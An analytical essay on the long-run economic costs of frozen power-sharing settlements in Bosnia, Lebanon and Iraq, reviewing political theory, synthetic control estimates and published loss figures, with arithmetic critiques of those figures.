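# Measuring the long-run costs of frozen power-sharing in Bosnia, Lebanon and Iraq

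## Three power-sharing settlements that stopped changing

Bosnia and Herzegovina, Lebanon and Iraq all divide public office among ethnic or religious communities. Bosnia has done so since the 1995 agreement that ended its war, Lebanon since independence in 1943 (with a large revision in 1989, at the end of its civil war), and Iraq since the American-led invasion of 2003. The main aim in each case was to keep any one community from ruling the others. Protesters, foreign governments and some of the countries' own leaders have since asked for different rules, mostly without success. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out what a country loses over decades when it cannot change how it shares power.

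### What "frozen" means

Power-sharing means rules or conventions that guarantee several groups a place in government. Its fullest form is consociation, an idea that the Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart introduced in 1969. In *Killing the Consociational Goose with the Golden Eggs (1)*, a study of Lebanon's political system, Leenders (2025) lists the four elements of consociation: a joint government of the groups' leaders, proportional allocation of posts, autonomy for each group in its own affairs, and mutual vetoes.

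Power-sharing is frozen when it persists because those it empowers can block its revision. Age alone does not show this, since a settlement may last because nearly everyone is content with it. A settlement counts as frozen if at least one of those who must agree to change the rules owes their office to them, and if serious attempts at revision have repeatedly failed. The number of failed attempts probably understates the problem, because politicians seldom propose reforms they expect to fail.

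Consociations can change over time. Lijphart's classic cases were the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland, and as Leenders notes, these countries later moved towards ordinary majority government or adopted federal structures.

### Bosnia under Dayton

The Dayton agreement of 1995 contains Bosnia's constitution. It gives most powers of government to two autonomous entities under a weak central state: the mainly Serb Republika Srpska and the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where most Bosniaks (largely Muslim) and Croats (largely Catholic) live. The central state has a three-member presidency. Federation voters elect the Bosniak and Croat members and Republika Srpska voters elect the Serb member, according to Kosmo's *Bosnien bekommt neue Staatsspitze* (2026). Vetoes exist throughout the central institutions. Two thirds of the members from either entity can defeat a bill in parliament.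 In the upper chamber, where each people has five seats, a majority of any one people's delegates can declare that a bill harms their vital interest. The bill then needs a majority in each of the three delegations. Dayton also created a foreign overseer, the High Representative, who can impose laws and remove officials, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) reports.

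A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the lower house and must also pass the upper chamber. In April 2006 a package of amendments that would have strengthened the central government fell two votes short. A Roma citizen and a Jewish citizen challenged the rule that only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs can serve in the presidency, and in December 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that it was discriminatory. In October 2026 voters still chose one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb. Parliament has passed only one constitutional amendment, in 2009, on the status of the small Brčko district.

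High Representatives have used their powers to get around this, but it is uncertain whether that will continue. Christian Schmidt, who rewrote parts of the electoral rules, announced his resignation in May 2026, and the governments that oversee the office have not agreed on a successor. The acting High Representative, the American diplomat Louis Crishock, has told politicians who want a different Constitutional Court to propose an amendment in parliament, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

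In Bosnia's elections of 4 October 2026, the SDA, the HDZ BiH and the SNSD again came first among Bosniak, Croat and Serb voters respectively, according to ABC Color's *Asume funciones la presidencia tripartita de Bosnia-Herzegovina elegida en octubre* (2026). Coalition talks soon stalled. Večernji list's *Što kažu najave iz krugova izbornih pobjednika* reports that people close to the winning parties expected a government in Republika Srpska by Christmas and one in the Federation at the end of February, with the central government still on hold. The High Representative's latest report to the United Nations found no progress on the conditions that foreign governments set in 2008 for closing the office, according to a summary in 24 часа's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*.

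### Lebanon under the National Pact and Taif

Lebanon's National Pact of 1943 was an unwritten understanding among the leaders of its largest sects. The president would be a Maronite Christian, the prime minister a Sunni Muslim and the speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim, and parliament would have six Christians for every five Muslims. The Taif agreement of 1989 kept power divided by sect but shifted some of the president's powers to the prime minister and split the seats equally between Christians and Muslims, with further divisions by denomination and district, according to Middle East Eye's *25 years of Taif*. Major cabinet decisions need the support of two thirds of the ministers, so a bloc with more than a third can stop them.

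On paper, Lebanon's sectarian power-sharing was temporary. Baker Institute's *Lebanon* notes that Taif lists the abolition of political sectarianism among its basic aims, and Libnanews' *Taif Agreement* (2026) describes the constitutional process for achieving it. Under Article 95, a national body chaired by the president plans the phases. Once voters elect a parliament without sectarian quotas, Article 22 provides for a Senate to represent the religious communities. Until then, Article 24 keeps parliamentary seats divided equally between Christians and Muslims. No parliament has taken the decisive step to end this system. Lebanon's leaders can block change by leaving the existing provisions unimplemented, without having to vote down an amendment as Bosnia's leaders can.

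Lebanon's division of power has changed substantially twice since 1943, both times after violence. The first change came in 1989, after fifteen years of war. The second came in 2008, when Hezbollah, the Shia party and armed movement, took over parts of Beirut with its allies and then won a blocking third of the cabinet in talks at Doha. This suggests that peaceful revision will be difficult, though two cases are too few to be sure.

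In March 2026, a week into a new war between Hezbollah and Israel, Lebanon's parliament extended its own term by two years and put off the election due in May. The vote was 76 to 41 with four abstentions, according to Naharnet's *Parliament postpones legislative elections by two years*. Several parties that opposed the extension accepted a delay until the war ended but saw no need for two years. The war was a real obstacle to an election, but the parliament elected in 2009 had also extended its term, three times in all, and sat until 2018.

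By late November 2026 Lebanon had no timetable for ending sectarian seats, and the argument had turned to what should happen first. On a single day, according to Libnanews, a senior Shia cleric asked for a parliament without sectarian quotas, another tied Hezbollah's weapons to an Israeli withdrawal, and a Christian member of parliament wanted the government to enforce its decisions on those weapons. In October, Prime Minister Nawaf Salam had argued that Taif never separated political reform from the dissolution of militias (Naharnet, *Salam says decisions of war and peace can't be taken outside state*, 2026). Each demand has some basis in the agreement, so each side can easily wait for another to go first.

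### Iraq's muhasasa

Muhasasa, Arabic for apportionment, is Iraq's practice of dividing ministries and posts among ethnic and sectarian parties. It rests on convention more than on written quotas. Since 2005 the president has been a Kurd, the prime minister a Shia Arab and the speaker of parliament a Sunni Arab, though no article of the 2005 constitution requires this. The parties bargain over ministries and other senior posts and divide them roughly in line with the seats each has won. The constitution recognises federalism, and the Kurdistan Region has its own parliament and government, but the constitution contains no general group veto like Bosnia's.

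Two failed attempts to end muhasasa suggest that a convention can be as hard to drop as a constitution, even though parties could simply stop following it. The mass protests of October 2019, which Iraqis call Tishreen, demanded an end to the system. They brought down a prime minister and led to a new electoral law, but the parties went on sharing out the ministries. After the 2021 election, the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, whose movement had won the most seats, tried to form a majority government with Sunni and Kurdish allies and leave his Shia rivals in opposition. The rivals blocked the election of a president, which requires a quorum of two thirds of parliament, by staying away. Sadr's members resigned in June 2022, and that October the remaining parties formed another broad coalition.

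Iraq also meets the test for "frozen", though its record is shorter than Bosnia's or Lebanon's. Iraqis elected a new parliament in November 2025, and in December its members chose a Sunni speaker, as the convention requires.

### Lijphart's case and Horowitz's charge

Lijphart argued that when people in a deeply divided society vote by community, majority rule lets the largest community win every time and gives the others little reason to accept the result. In his view, guaranteed shares of power and vetoes remove the fear of permanent defeat, so leaders, whom he took to be more moderate than their followers, can strike bargains across the divide. In a 1971 passage that Leenders quotes, he called this system, consociation, "an expensive type of government" and conceded that it is slow and indecisive, but thought stability and democracy justified it. He and his followers also listed conditions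 that favour success, such as groups of similar size, few groups, and rough economic equality. Lebanon has 18 recognised sects, and its top 1 percent receives almost a quarter of national income. Leenders checks the country against the full list and finds that it clearly meets only one condition, a small population. Lebanon is therefore a hard test of the theory, and its failures are weaker evidence about consociation in more favourable places.

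The American political scientist Donald Horowitz has long argued the other side, and his 2014 article, *Ethnic Power Sharing: Three Big Problems*, treats immobility as a central problem. Groups obtain their strongest guarantees when they are most afraid, typically at the end of a war and under pressure from outside mediators. The vetoes that reassure them then stop the government from acting. These vetoes outlast the fear because removing them requires their holders' consent. Horowitz prefers electoral rules under which politicians need votes from outside their own group, so that moderation helps them win office. But the article's other two problems weaken the case for this remedy, since divided countries rarely adopt such arrangements, and those that are adopted tend to decay.

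Lijphart and Horowitz both accept that consociation is slow. Lijphart treats the slowness as a drawback that a country accepts in exchange for peace, but Horowitz's argument implies that the harm can keep growing after the danger has passed. Whether power-sharing prevents war is a separate question. Bahout (2016), in *The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement*, credits Lebanon's system with helping to prevent war even as the system broke down.

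### Four routes from freezing to cost

Delay is the most visible cost. Every holder of a veto can ask for something in return for consent, so even a decision that would benefit everybody can wait for years. Bosnia's central institutions have no legal means of enforcing a deadline for forming a government, and the parties took more than a year to form one after the 2010 and 2018 elections, according to Mondo's *Zastoj u pregovorima o formiranju vlasti na nivou BiH*. The Federation has such means because the High Representative imposed them. Bosnia became an EU candidate in 2022, but formal negotiations have not begun, which ABC Color attributes to domestic disagreement over judicial reform and the choice of a chief negotiator.

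A party that is guaranteed a ministry can also staff it with loyalists and direct its contracts to friends, and the ministry then works less well. Most critics regard this patronage as a side effect of consociation, but Leenders argues that in Lebanon the sharing of spoils held the system together, so it worked only while outside money kept arriving. Remittances fell from 26 percent of national income in 2004 to 13 percent in 2018, and foreign direct investment fell from 15 percent in 2009 to 4 percent in 2019. If Leenders is right, the damage can stay hidden for decades and then appear all at once, and a study that ends before then will miss it.

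Voters have little power to remove a government. They can vote against their own community's party, at the risk of weakening their community in the next round of bargaining, but they usually have no say over the other communities' parties, which will sit in the same coalition. The political scientist John Hulsey has described Bosnia as having three party systems, one for each people. Elections can still change who holds office. In 2026 the HDZ BiH regained the Croat seat on Bosnia's presidency after eight years, and the Bosniak member comes from the Social Democrats rather than the SDA.

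Finally, a frozen settlement can do harm through people's expectations. A firm deciding on a ten-year investment, or a graduate deciding where to live, has to guess what the country will be like later. If both conclude that the rules will stay as they are, the firm builds elsewhere and the graduate leaves, without any particular decision going wrong. Bosnia, for example, still has no law on who owns state property, and Crishock linked that gap to investment across the country in the remarks that N1 reported. Emigration may also help keep the system frozen, since the people most impatient with it often leave.

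These routes overlap. A veto, a badly run ministry and a wary investor may together keep a power station from being built, so adding separate estimates for each would count some of the loss twice.

### Compared with what?

The harm done by frozen power-sharing can't be measured from a country's own record, because other things were happening at the same time. Nadim Shehadi, in Arab News' *The three key challenges facing Lebanon*, describes more than 29 months of near-complete paralysis between 2013 and 2016, with no presidential or parliamentary election and key posts in the judiciary and the army unfilled. He also mentions the war in neighbouring Syria and a boycott by Lebanon's main economic partners in the Gulf. Some of the damage in those years would have occurred under any constitution.

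Researchers therefore need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the thing whose effect they want to measure. If they compare Lebanon with a similar country that has no power-sharing, they measure the effect of power-sharing as a whole, and must ask whether Lebanon would have stayed at peace without it. If they compare it with a Lebanon that had the same settlement in 1989 but could revise it afterwards, they measure the effect of the freeze alone. The second comparison fits the question better but is much harder to make, because few countries resemble that hypothetical Lebanon.

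It also matters what shape the loss takes. A level loss lowers income by a fixed share: if a country ends up 10 percent poorer than it would have been, it stays 10 percent poorer. A growth loss lowers the yearly rate of growth, so the gap widens. If income would have grown at a rate *g* and instead grows at *g* − *d*, then after *t* years it stands at

$$\left(\frac{1+g-d}{1+g}\right)^{t}$$

of what it would have been. Take growth of 3 percent instead of 4 for 30 years. Starting from 100, income reaches 243 instead of 324, which is about a quarter lower.

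A one-off loss in the level of output and a loss of growth can look the same for a long time. A country that grows at 3 percent a year instead of 4 is about 10 percent behind after eleven years, the same as if it had suffered a one-off loss of 10 percent. By year 30 the growth loss is two and a half times as large. It has been 31 years since Dayton in Bosnia, 37 since Taif in Lebanon and 23 since the invasion of Iraq. That should be long enough to tell the two kinds of loss apart, but wars, oil prices and a banking collapse have disrupted the series.

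## Estimating lost income: the method and the figures for Lebanon

Published estimates of what sectarian politics has cost Lebanon range from about 5 percent of income to well over half. Most of the spread comes from the choice of comparison. The large estimates mainly measure the effect of the civil war. The one that comes closest to measuring the cost of deadlock shows a small loss that becomes a gain within a few years.

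### Four things to compare Lebanon with

A researcher who wants a counterfactual for Lebanon has four obvious places to look.

| Comparison | What the difference in income measures |
|---|---|
| A similar country that had no war | The cost of everything that went wrong, including the war, the settlement and later shocks |
| A similar country after a war, without power-sharing | The cost or benefit of choosing power-sharing to end a war |
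| The same country in its less deadlocked years | The cost of deadlock, with power-sharing in place throughout |
| The same country at war again | What the settlement is worth, if it prevents war |

Peaceful countries are the easiest comparisons to find, and they produce the largest estimates of Lebanon's lost income. *Promoting Poverty Reduction and Shared Prosperity* (World Bank, 2015) reports that the war of 1975–1990 halved Lebanon's economy. *Post-war Lebanon and the influence of international financial institutions* (Sherry, 2014) puts real output per head in 1990 at one third of its 1974 level. The two figures are not very consistent, but a fall of either size is enough to leave Lebanon behind its peaceful peers for decades under any constitution.

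Countries that also had a war but settled it without power-sharing would be a fairer comparison, but there are few of them, and their wars often ended differently. Where one side won outright, the winner could rebuild the state on its own terms. Power-sharing tends to follow a stalemate, so a simple difference in income between the two groups mixes the effect of the settlement with the effect of the stalemate. The World Bank describes Lebanon's post-conflict recovery as comparatively strong. This counts against the view that power-sharing was very costly in the 1990s, although economies often grow fast for a while after a deep fall.

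Comparing Lebanon in two different periods gets closest to the cost of the freeze, because the sects, banks and neighbours are the same in both. The withdrawal of Syrian troops in April 2005 is a plausible turning point. Syria had often acted as the broker when the sects could not agree, and after it left, according to the World Bank, vetoes became more powerful and paralysis increased sharply. But Rafiq Hariri, a former prime minister, was also assassinated in 2005, and there was a war with Israel in 2006. Deadlocked years tend to be bad for other reasons too, some of which also cause the deadlock.

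The comparison with renewed war measures how much income the settlement saves. Bahout argues that power-sharing has helped to keep the peace, which income data can't confirm or refute. If he is right, the system could cost Lebanon 5 percent of its income every year and still cost far less than a war that takes half.

### How synthetic control works

The usual way to compare a country with others is synthetic control. Researchers build a weighted average of other countries that matches the country before an event, then compare the two afterwards. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 in a study of the economic cost of conflict in the Basque Country. Spruk (2020), in *Synthetic Growth Analysis and Western Australian Economic History*, calls it arguably the most important innovation in evaluation research of the previous fifteen years. The method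 is appealing for a case like Lebanon because no single country closely resembles it, but a mixture of countries might.

Salti (2013) applied the method to Lebanon's troubles after 2005 in *The economic cost of political instability*. The paper is a convenient example because she sets out the steps.

Salti takes the wave of instability that began in 2005 as the event and the calmer years from 2000 to 2004 as the baseline. She then picks the donors, the countries that may enter the mixture. A donor should resemble Lebanon but not have suffered the event itself. She uses eleven: Armenia, Bosnia, Bulgaria, Croatia, Georgia, Jordan, Macedonia, Malta, Montenegro, Serbia and Tunisia.

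Next come the weights. Salti lists six characteristics that economists use to predict growth: the shares of agriculture, industry, services and manufacturing in output, the investment rate and population density. Write $X_{1m}$ for Lebanon's value of characteristic $m$ before the event and $X_{jm}$ for donor $j$'s value. The weights $w_j$ are the ones that solve

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{m} v_m\left(X_{1m}-\sum_{j} w_j X_{jm}\right)^2 \quad \text{with } w_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

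In matrix form the expression is $(X_1-X_0W)'V(X_1-X_0W)$. The diagonal entries $v_m$ of $V$ determine how much each characteristic counts. Salti chooses them so that the mixture's income per head tracks Lebanon's as closely as possible in 2000–2004.

The comparison mixture for Lebanon is 75.1 percent Bosnia and 24.9 percent Malta, and the other nine donor countries have zero weight. In the baseline years, average income per head was $9,129 in the mixture, $9,030 in Lebanon and $7,756 in a simple average of the eleven donors. Other characteristics match less well. For example, services made up 71 percent of Lebanon's output and 63 percent of the mixture's.

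After the event, the estimated effect in year $t$ is the gap between Lebanon's actual income and the mixture's:

$$\text{gap}_t = Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_j Y_{jt}.$$

The weights stay fixed. If the weighted average of the donor countries would have kept tracking Lebanon without the event, the gap between the two is the event's effect. A boom or recession in a donor country also changes the gap.

The rule that weights cannot be negative and must add up to one keeps the mixture inside the range of real countries, but it can make a good match impossible for an unusual country. *From Revolution to Ruin* (2025), a study of Yemen's collapse, uses a looser rule that allows negative weights and reports a pre-2011 matching error more than 40 percent smaller than with the standard method. But negative weights are hard to interpret, because the counterfactual shrinks when a donor with a negative weight grows.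 A more flexible formula can also fit the past well by luck.

Finally, the researcher can run placebo tests. In the first kind, the researcher pretends that the event hit each donor in turn and computes the gap for each. If Lebanon's gap is larger than nearly all the others, chance is an unlikely explanation. With $J$ donors, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(J+1)$. Salti uses eleven donors, which makes the minimum 1/12, or about 8 percent, so the result would miss the usual 5 percent threshold even if Lebanon had the largest gap. Salti does not run this test. In the second kind, the researcher moves the event to an earlier date, when no gap should open.

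If a country passes these tests, something unusual probably happened there after the chosen date. A war, a run on the banks or a constitutional deadlock could equally produce that result, so the researcher still has to argue for which one was responsible.

### Emery and Spruk's 57 percent

The largest of the synthetic control estimates comes from *Long-term effects of sectarian politics* (Emery and Spruk, 2024). Emery and Spruk match Lebanon with other countries on growth and development before a 1950s uprising between Maronite Christian and Sunni Muslim factions. They attribute the later gap between Lebanon and those countries to sectarian politics in a weak state.

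According to the abstract of *Long-term effects of sectarian politics*, Lebanon's income per head "down to the present day" is on average 57 percent below that of its synthetic control group. A summary in the EBSCO database says income today is 41 to 59 percent lower. The two are compatible if 57 percent is a central estimate and the range covers different versions of the calculation. A simpler explanation may be that the range is a mistake. An income 59 percent below the counterfactual is 41 percent of it, so whoever wrote the summary may have turned one estimate into a range by confusing the share lost with the share left.

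That is a guess, but such slips are easy to make. *Revolutions as Structural Breaks* (2025), on Iran after 1979, gives Iran's income as 0.49 of its counterfactual, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.54. The text converts that interval to 46 to 54 percent below the counterfactual, but the upper end should be 56. For Lebanon, the 57 percent in the Lebanon paper's abstract is the safer figure to cite.

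Both summaries also date the uprising to 1956, but the usual date is 1958. Makdisi and Marktanner (2008), in *Trapped by Consociationalism*, connect it with the fall of Iraq's monarchy and the union of Egypt and Syria, both in 1958, and describe it as a limited conflict between pro-Western and anti-Western factions. Dating the uprising two years early does little harm by itself, because the gap should stay near zero until the fighting begins. But the uprising cannot explain a gap that opens in 1956 or 1957.

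A more serious difficulty is that Lebanon had shared power by sect since 1943, including the years of independence before 1956 on which the match relies. If power-sharing had already made Lebanon poorer by then, the synthetic Lebanon starts out poorer too, and the gap leaves out that loss. Emery and Spruk therefore estimate the effect of a breakdown within a power-sharing system, not the effect of having such a system, and still less the effect of being unable to revise one.

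The civil war could also account for most or all of a 57 percent gap in later decades. By Sherry's figure, Lebanon's income in 1990 was one third of its 1974 level. If the comparison countries had not grown at all in those sixteen years, the war years alone would have left Lebanon 67 percent behind them in 1990. If they had grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been 76 percent behind.

In reply, Emery and Spruk report that the result survives placebo tests across countries and dates and does not seem to come from later shocks. They can also argue that the uprising weakened the state and so helped to bring about the civil war, which would justify counting the war's costs. That is reasonable, but it makes the 57 percent an estimate of the income lost to sectarian conflict, including the war, so anyone deciding whether to reform the present settlement needs a different estimate.

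Knowing the gap in 1974 would do much to settle the argument. By then the uprising was sixteen years in the past, power-sharing was in place and the civil war had not started. Makdisi and Marktanner say that before the war the economy was growing at 6 to 7 percent a year and incomes were relatively high. For a gap of 57 percent to open between 1958 and 1974, the comparison countries would have had to grow at about 12 percent a year, assuming similar population growth. It is much more likely that most of the gap opened after 1975.

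Lebanon's neighbourhood probably accounts for some of the gap too. Using the same method, Kovac and Spruk (2025) estimate in *The Economic Dividends of Peace* that peace with Israel raised Jordan's income per head by more than 20 percent. Lebanon has no such treaty. If a treaty had also raised Lebanon's income by 20 percent, which is far from certain, its income would rise from 43 percent of the counterfactual to about 52 percent, and the unexplained gap would shrink from 57 percent to 48. But Lebanon's own vetoes may have helped to rule out a treaty, in which case part of this loss should still be attributed to the power-sharing settlement.

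Some citations also misdescribe what the estimate measures. *Ethnic Conflicts, Civil War and Economic Growth* (2025), a paper on the former Yugoslavia, lists it as a study of "the rise of Hezbollah and sectarian clashes", but Hezbollah emerged in the 1980s, more than two decades after the uprising.

### Salti's loss of 5 percent and gain of 6

Salti estimates that instability cost Lebanon about 5 percent of income per head between 2005 and 2008, and that the calm after the Doha agreement of May 2008 raised it by about 6 percent. The yearly gaps are more informative than these overall figures.

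| Year | Gap per head | Percent | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | −$360 | −3.8 | Hariri's assassination, Syrian withdrawal |
| 2006 | −$665 | −6.9 | War with Israel, ministers resign in November |
| 2007 | −$640 | −6.3 | Opposition sit-in, fighting at the Nahr al-Bared refugee camp |
| 2008 | +$30 | +0.3 | Clashes in May, then the Doha agreement |
| 2009 | +$648 | +5.5 | Relative calm |
| 2010 | +$1,260 | +10.0 | Relative calm |

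The losses add up to $1,665 per head and the gains to $1,938, so Lebanon came out slightly ahead of its synthetic control over the six years. Instability may still have reduced income, since a calm Lebanon might have had the later gains without the earlier losses. The pattern looks like a temporary loss of output, with no sign of a permanent drop or slower growth.

The annual figures don't show how much of the loss comes from deadlock. Only 2005 lies entirely before the war with Israel, and that year's problem was an assassination and a series of bombings. The war lasted about a month in the summer of 2006 and, according to the World Bank, did direct damage of $2.8 billion. The deadlock began that November, when ministers walked out of the cabinet, and lasted until Doha. So 2007 is the one full year of deadlock, and the gap hardly moved between 2006 and 2007. Perhaps deadlock cost little,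 or perhaps it prevented a recovery from the war that Lebanon would have made in 2007 with a working government.

Salti also looks at monthly data on cement deliveries, building permits, bank deposits, trade and airport traffic. The assassination and the 2006 war show up clearly, but most of the other political shocks don't, and the number of violent incidents in a month predicts very little. The share of cheques written in Lebanese pounds does follow the deadlock closely. It fell steadily from the ministers' resignation until the Doha deal, then recovered. People seem to have worried about the currency long before they stopped building or trading.

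The gain after 2008 also has a competing explanation. During the global financial crisis, Lebanese expatriates and Arab investors moved money from Western banks to Lebanese ones. Salti acknowledges this windfall and argues that it was possible only because the country had calmed down. She may be right, but the same crisis pushed Bosnia and Malta into recession in 2009, which made Lebanon look better by comparison. She also notes that much of the money probably went into consumption, so it's doubtful that the higher income would have lasted.

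Bosnia, which has a frozen power-sharing settlement of its own, makes up three quarters of the stable, counterfactual Lebanon. If such settlements slow growth in both places, part of that cost cancels out when Salti subtracts one income from the other. Any fixed loss that Lebanon already suffered in 2000–2004 also drops out, because the method matches incomes in those years. Her estimate therefore measures the effect of instability on top of power-sharing. Nor did the Doha agreement reform the system, since it added another veto by giving the opposition a blocking third.

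Salti's output figures for 2004–2011 were probably provisional. She dated her paper April 2012, and the World Bank takes its figures for those years from national accounts that Lebanon's statistical office published in July 2013.

Between the deadlocked year of 2007 and the calmer year of 2009, Lebanon's position relative to the mixture improved by about 12 percentage points. Recovery from the war, the deposit windfall and the recession elsewhere all contributed to this improvement, so 12 percent is probably an upper bound on the gain from ending the deadlock. A rough range of zero to 6 percent of income lost for each year of deadlock seems more plausible. No other published figure for Lebanon comes as close to measuring the cost of the freeze, but this one covers only an acute episode and would not capture a slow loss from decades of unrevised rules.

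### Makdisi and Marktanner's simulated losses

Makdisi and Marktanner instead estimate equations in which income per head, democracy, inequality, manufacturing exports and investment affect one another, using data from countries around the world between 1961 and 2004. They then use the results to simulate Lebanon from 1970 to 2005 under different conditions.

The distinctive part is an index of vulnerability to outside intervention. It multiplies Muslim–Christian polarisation ($MCP$), which is highest when the two groups are of equal size, by a measure of how undemocratic the neighbours are. With regional democracy ($REGPOL$) on a scale from −10 to 10, the index is

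$$OIV = MCP \times \left(1-\frac{REGPOL+10}{20}\right).$$

For Lebanon in the early 2000s, polarisation is 90 and the region's democracy score is −4, which gives an index of about 63. The index would be zero if every neighbour were a full democracy.

Each simulation starts from an income of $4,000 per head in 1970, in constant dollars of the year 2000.

| Simulation | Yearly growth | Income per head in 2005 |
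|---|---|---|
| War, close to what happened | 3% to 1975, −5% to 1990, then 7% | $5,263 |
| No war | 3% | $11,255 |
| No war, world-average regional oil exports | 4.2% | $16,882 |
| No war, no Arab–Israeli conflict | 4.6% | $19,305 |
| No war and neither outside factor | 5.8% | $28,778 |

The headline loss of roughly $23,500 is the difference between the bottom row and the top one. The simulations remove the war, the region's oil and the Arab–Israeli conflict, but despite the paper's title, none of them removes power-sharing. Lebanon's polarisation stays at 90 throughout, and because it describes the population, it would be the same under any constitution. Makdisi and Marktanner make their case against consociation in the text, arguing, for example, that sectarian interests defeated the social reforms President Fouad Chehab began in 1958–59. That may well be true, but the simulations don't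 test that claim.

The bottom row is also hard to believe. An income of $28,778 would have made Lebanon about a third richer than Western Europe, whose average in the paper's own data was $21,800 in 2001–2004. The paper seems to confuse levels with growth. As Makdisi and Marktanner describe them, the regressions explain the logarithm of income per head, so a coefficient gives a percentage change in the level of income. Bringing the region's oil exports down to the world average would then raise Lebanon's income once, by 1.2 percent, but the simulation adds 1.2 percentage points to growth in each of 35 years. The two outside factors would add 2.8 percent, or about $315, to income without war in 2005 if treated as level effects, but more than $17,500 if compounded as growth effects.

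The comparison between the top two rows is more useful. Income in the war simulation ends 53 percent below income without war. This is close to Emery and Spruk's 57 percent and supports the suspicion that the civil war accounts for most of their gap. But the result depends heavily on the 3 percent baseline growth that Makdisi and Marktanner assumed. With 2 percent growth, the estimated loss by 2005 falls to 34 percent of income, and with 4 percent it rises to 67 percent.

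### The World Bank's 9 percent and the missing $50 billion

The simplest figure to quote comes from the World Bank's 2015 diagnostic, which estimates that confessional governance, its term for Lebanon's sectarian power-sharing, costs 9 percent of GDP a year. The diagnostic cites only "Chaaban, 2014" and does not explain the method. No public copy of that work has turned up, so readers cannot tell what comparison produced the 9 percent. It might be a tally of public waste, such as the transfers that keep the state electricity company running, or an estimate of output that the economy never produced. The figure should carry very little weight until someone produces the calculation.

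The Bank's wider diagnosis doesn't depend on this number. Its staff scored a long list of obstacles to development on five criteria and identified confessional governance as one of two overarching obstacles, alongside conflict and violence. This diagnosis reflects expert judgement about what holds Lebanon back and doesn't estimate the size of the loss.

Rahbani (2015) soon derived a larger claim from the 9 percent figure. She reported in *GDP at half potential due to confessional governance* that Lebanon's GDP would have been more than $100 billion, instead of $50 billion, without 25 years of confessional government, and she attributed the claim to the World Bank.

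The arithmetic is wrong because a loss of 9 percent of GDP in each year is a level loss. If Lebanon produced $50 billion after losing 9 percent of its potential GDP, its potential GDP was 50 / 0.91, or about $55 billion, regardless of how long the loss had lasted.

To double GDP in 25 years, growth has to be higher every year:

$$2^{1/25}-1 \approx 0.028.$$

That is about 2.8 percentage points a year. Lebanon's economy grew by an average of 4.4 percent a year between 1992 and 2014, so without sectarian government it would have had to grow by a little over 7 percent a year for a quarter of a century. The same article estimates that the Syrian war reduced Lebanon's growth by 2.9 percentage points in each year of conflict. For the income estimate to be right, sectarian government would have to have reduced growth by about as much every year since 1990.

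One way to reach roughly $100 billion is to add the yearly losses to current GDP. Rahbani gives GDP at the start of the 1990s as $3 billion. If it grew smoothly to $50 billion over 25 years, losses of 9 percent of each year's GDP would total roughly $40 billion. Adding that to the current $50 billion gives about $90 billion, close to the press figure. But GDP measures a single year's output, and only about $4.5 billion of the $40 billion was lost in the last year.

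A lasting loss in the level of GDP can lower growth if the missing money would have been invested. Lebanon invested about 21 percent of GDP in 2000–2004, according to Salti's data. If that rate of investment goes with growth of 4.4 percent, investing another 9 percent of GDP might have added 1.9 points to growth, and GDP after 25 years would have been about $79 billion. This estimate is generous because it attributes all growth to investment and assumes that people would have invested all the extra income, but it is still well short of double.

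### When the series runs past 2019

Extending the estimates past October 2019, when Lebanon's financial crisis broke out, changes some of them a great deal. Suppose real income per head fell by a third, roughly the scale of the collapse. If Lebanon had kept pace with Salti's mixture from 2010 until the crisis, its lead of 10 percent would have become a deficit of 27 percent. An income at 43 percent of its counterfactual, as in Emery and Spruk, would have dropped to 29 percent, although an average over six decades would move by only a point or so. It is less clear how much of the new loss the settlement caused. Assouad (2021) blames three decades of misrule by an intertwined political and business elite. *The Political Economy of Postwar Reconstruction in Lebanon* traces an earlier fiscal crisis partly to spending needs that Taif created by calling for less inequality between groups, and also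 criticises a monetary policy that put the exchange rate and the banks first. If the deposits that flowed in after 2008 helped to sustain that policy, some of the gain that Salti measured came at the expense of income after 2019. But the pandemic and the August 2020 explosion in Beirut's port fall in the same period, and a government without sectarian quotas could have defended the same exchange rate for just as long.

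## Lost growth in Bosnia and Iraq, and across countries

Salti estimated the economic cost of a period of deadlock in Lebanon, but nobody seems to have done the same for Bosnia or Iraq, where the evidence is less direct. Bosnia is about a fifth poorer than the average of Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia, but it also had by far the worst war of the four. Iraq's output follows oil so closely that it is a poor measure of how well the country is governed. In African democracies, bringing more ethnic groups into government seems to have raised growth, which weakens the case that power-sharing itself is to blame for lost growth.

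### Bosnia and its neighbours

The usual measure is GDP per head in purchasing power standards, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. The table uses Eurostat's first estimates for 2025, taken from *GDP and AIC per capita in purchasing power standards for 2025* (2026), a release by Montenegro's statistical office, MONSTAT.

| Country | GDP per head, 2025 (EU = 100) | Bosnia's shortfall |
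|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 36 | |
| Albania | 43 | 16% |
| North Macedonia | 43 | 16% |
| Serbia | 52 | 31% |
| Croatia | 78 | 54% |

In 2024 Bosnia stood at 35, Albania and North Macedonia at 42 and Serbia at 52, according to Euronews (2026). Bosnia has gained some ground on the EU since 2003, but so has every other candidate except Ukraine, according to the think tank Bruegel, quoted in IntelliNews' *Western Balkans gradually gaining on EU economies, but Ukraine falls further behind*.

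Figures for the late 1990s are rough because much of the Bosnian economy went unrecorded. Around 2000, Bosnia's GDP per person was probably between a fifth and a quarter of the EU average. That implies a gain of about half a percentage point a year since then, some of which came from postwar rebuilding.

How long full convergence takes depends on how much faster Bosnia grows than the EU. If Bosnian income per head starts at 36 percent of the EU average and gains on it by a fraction *d* each year, it reaches the average after

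$$T=\frac{\ln(1/0.36)}{\ln(1+d)}$$

years. Replacing the 1 in the numerator with 0.52 or 0.78 gives the time to reach the present relative position of Serbia or Croatia.

| Yearly gain on the EU | Years to Serbia's 52 | Years to Croatia's 78 | Years to the EU average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37 | 78 | 103 |
| 1.5% | 25 | 52 | 69 |
| 2% | 19 | 39 | 52 |
| 3% | 12 | 26 | 35 |

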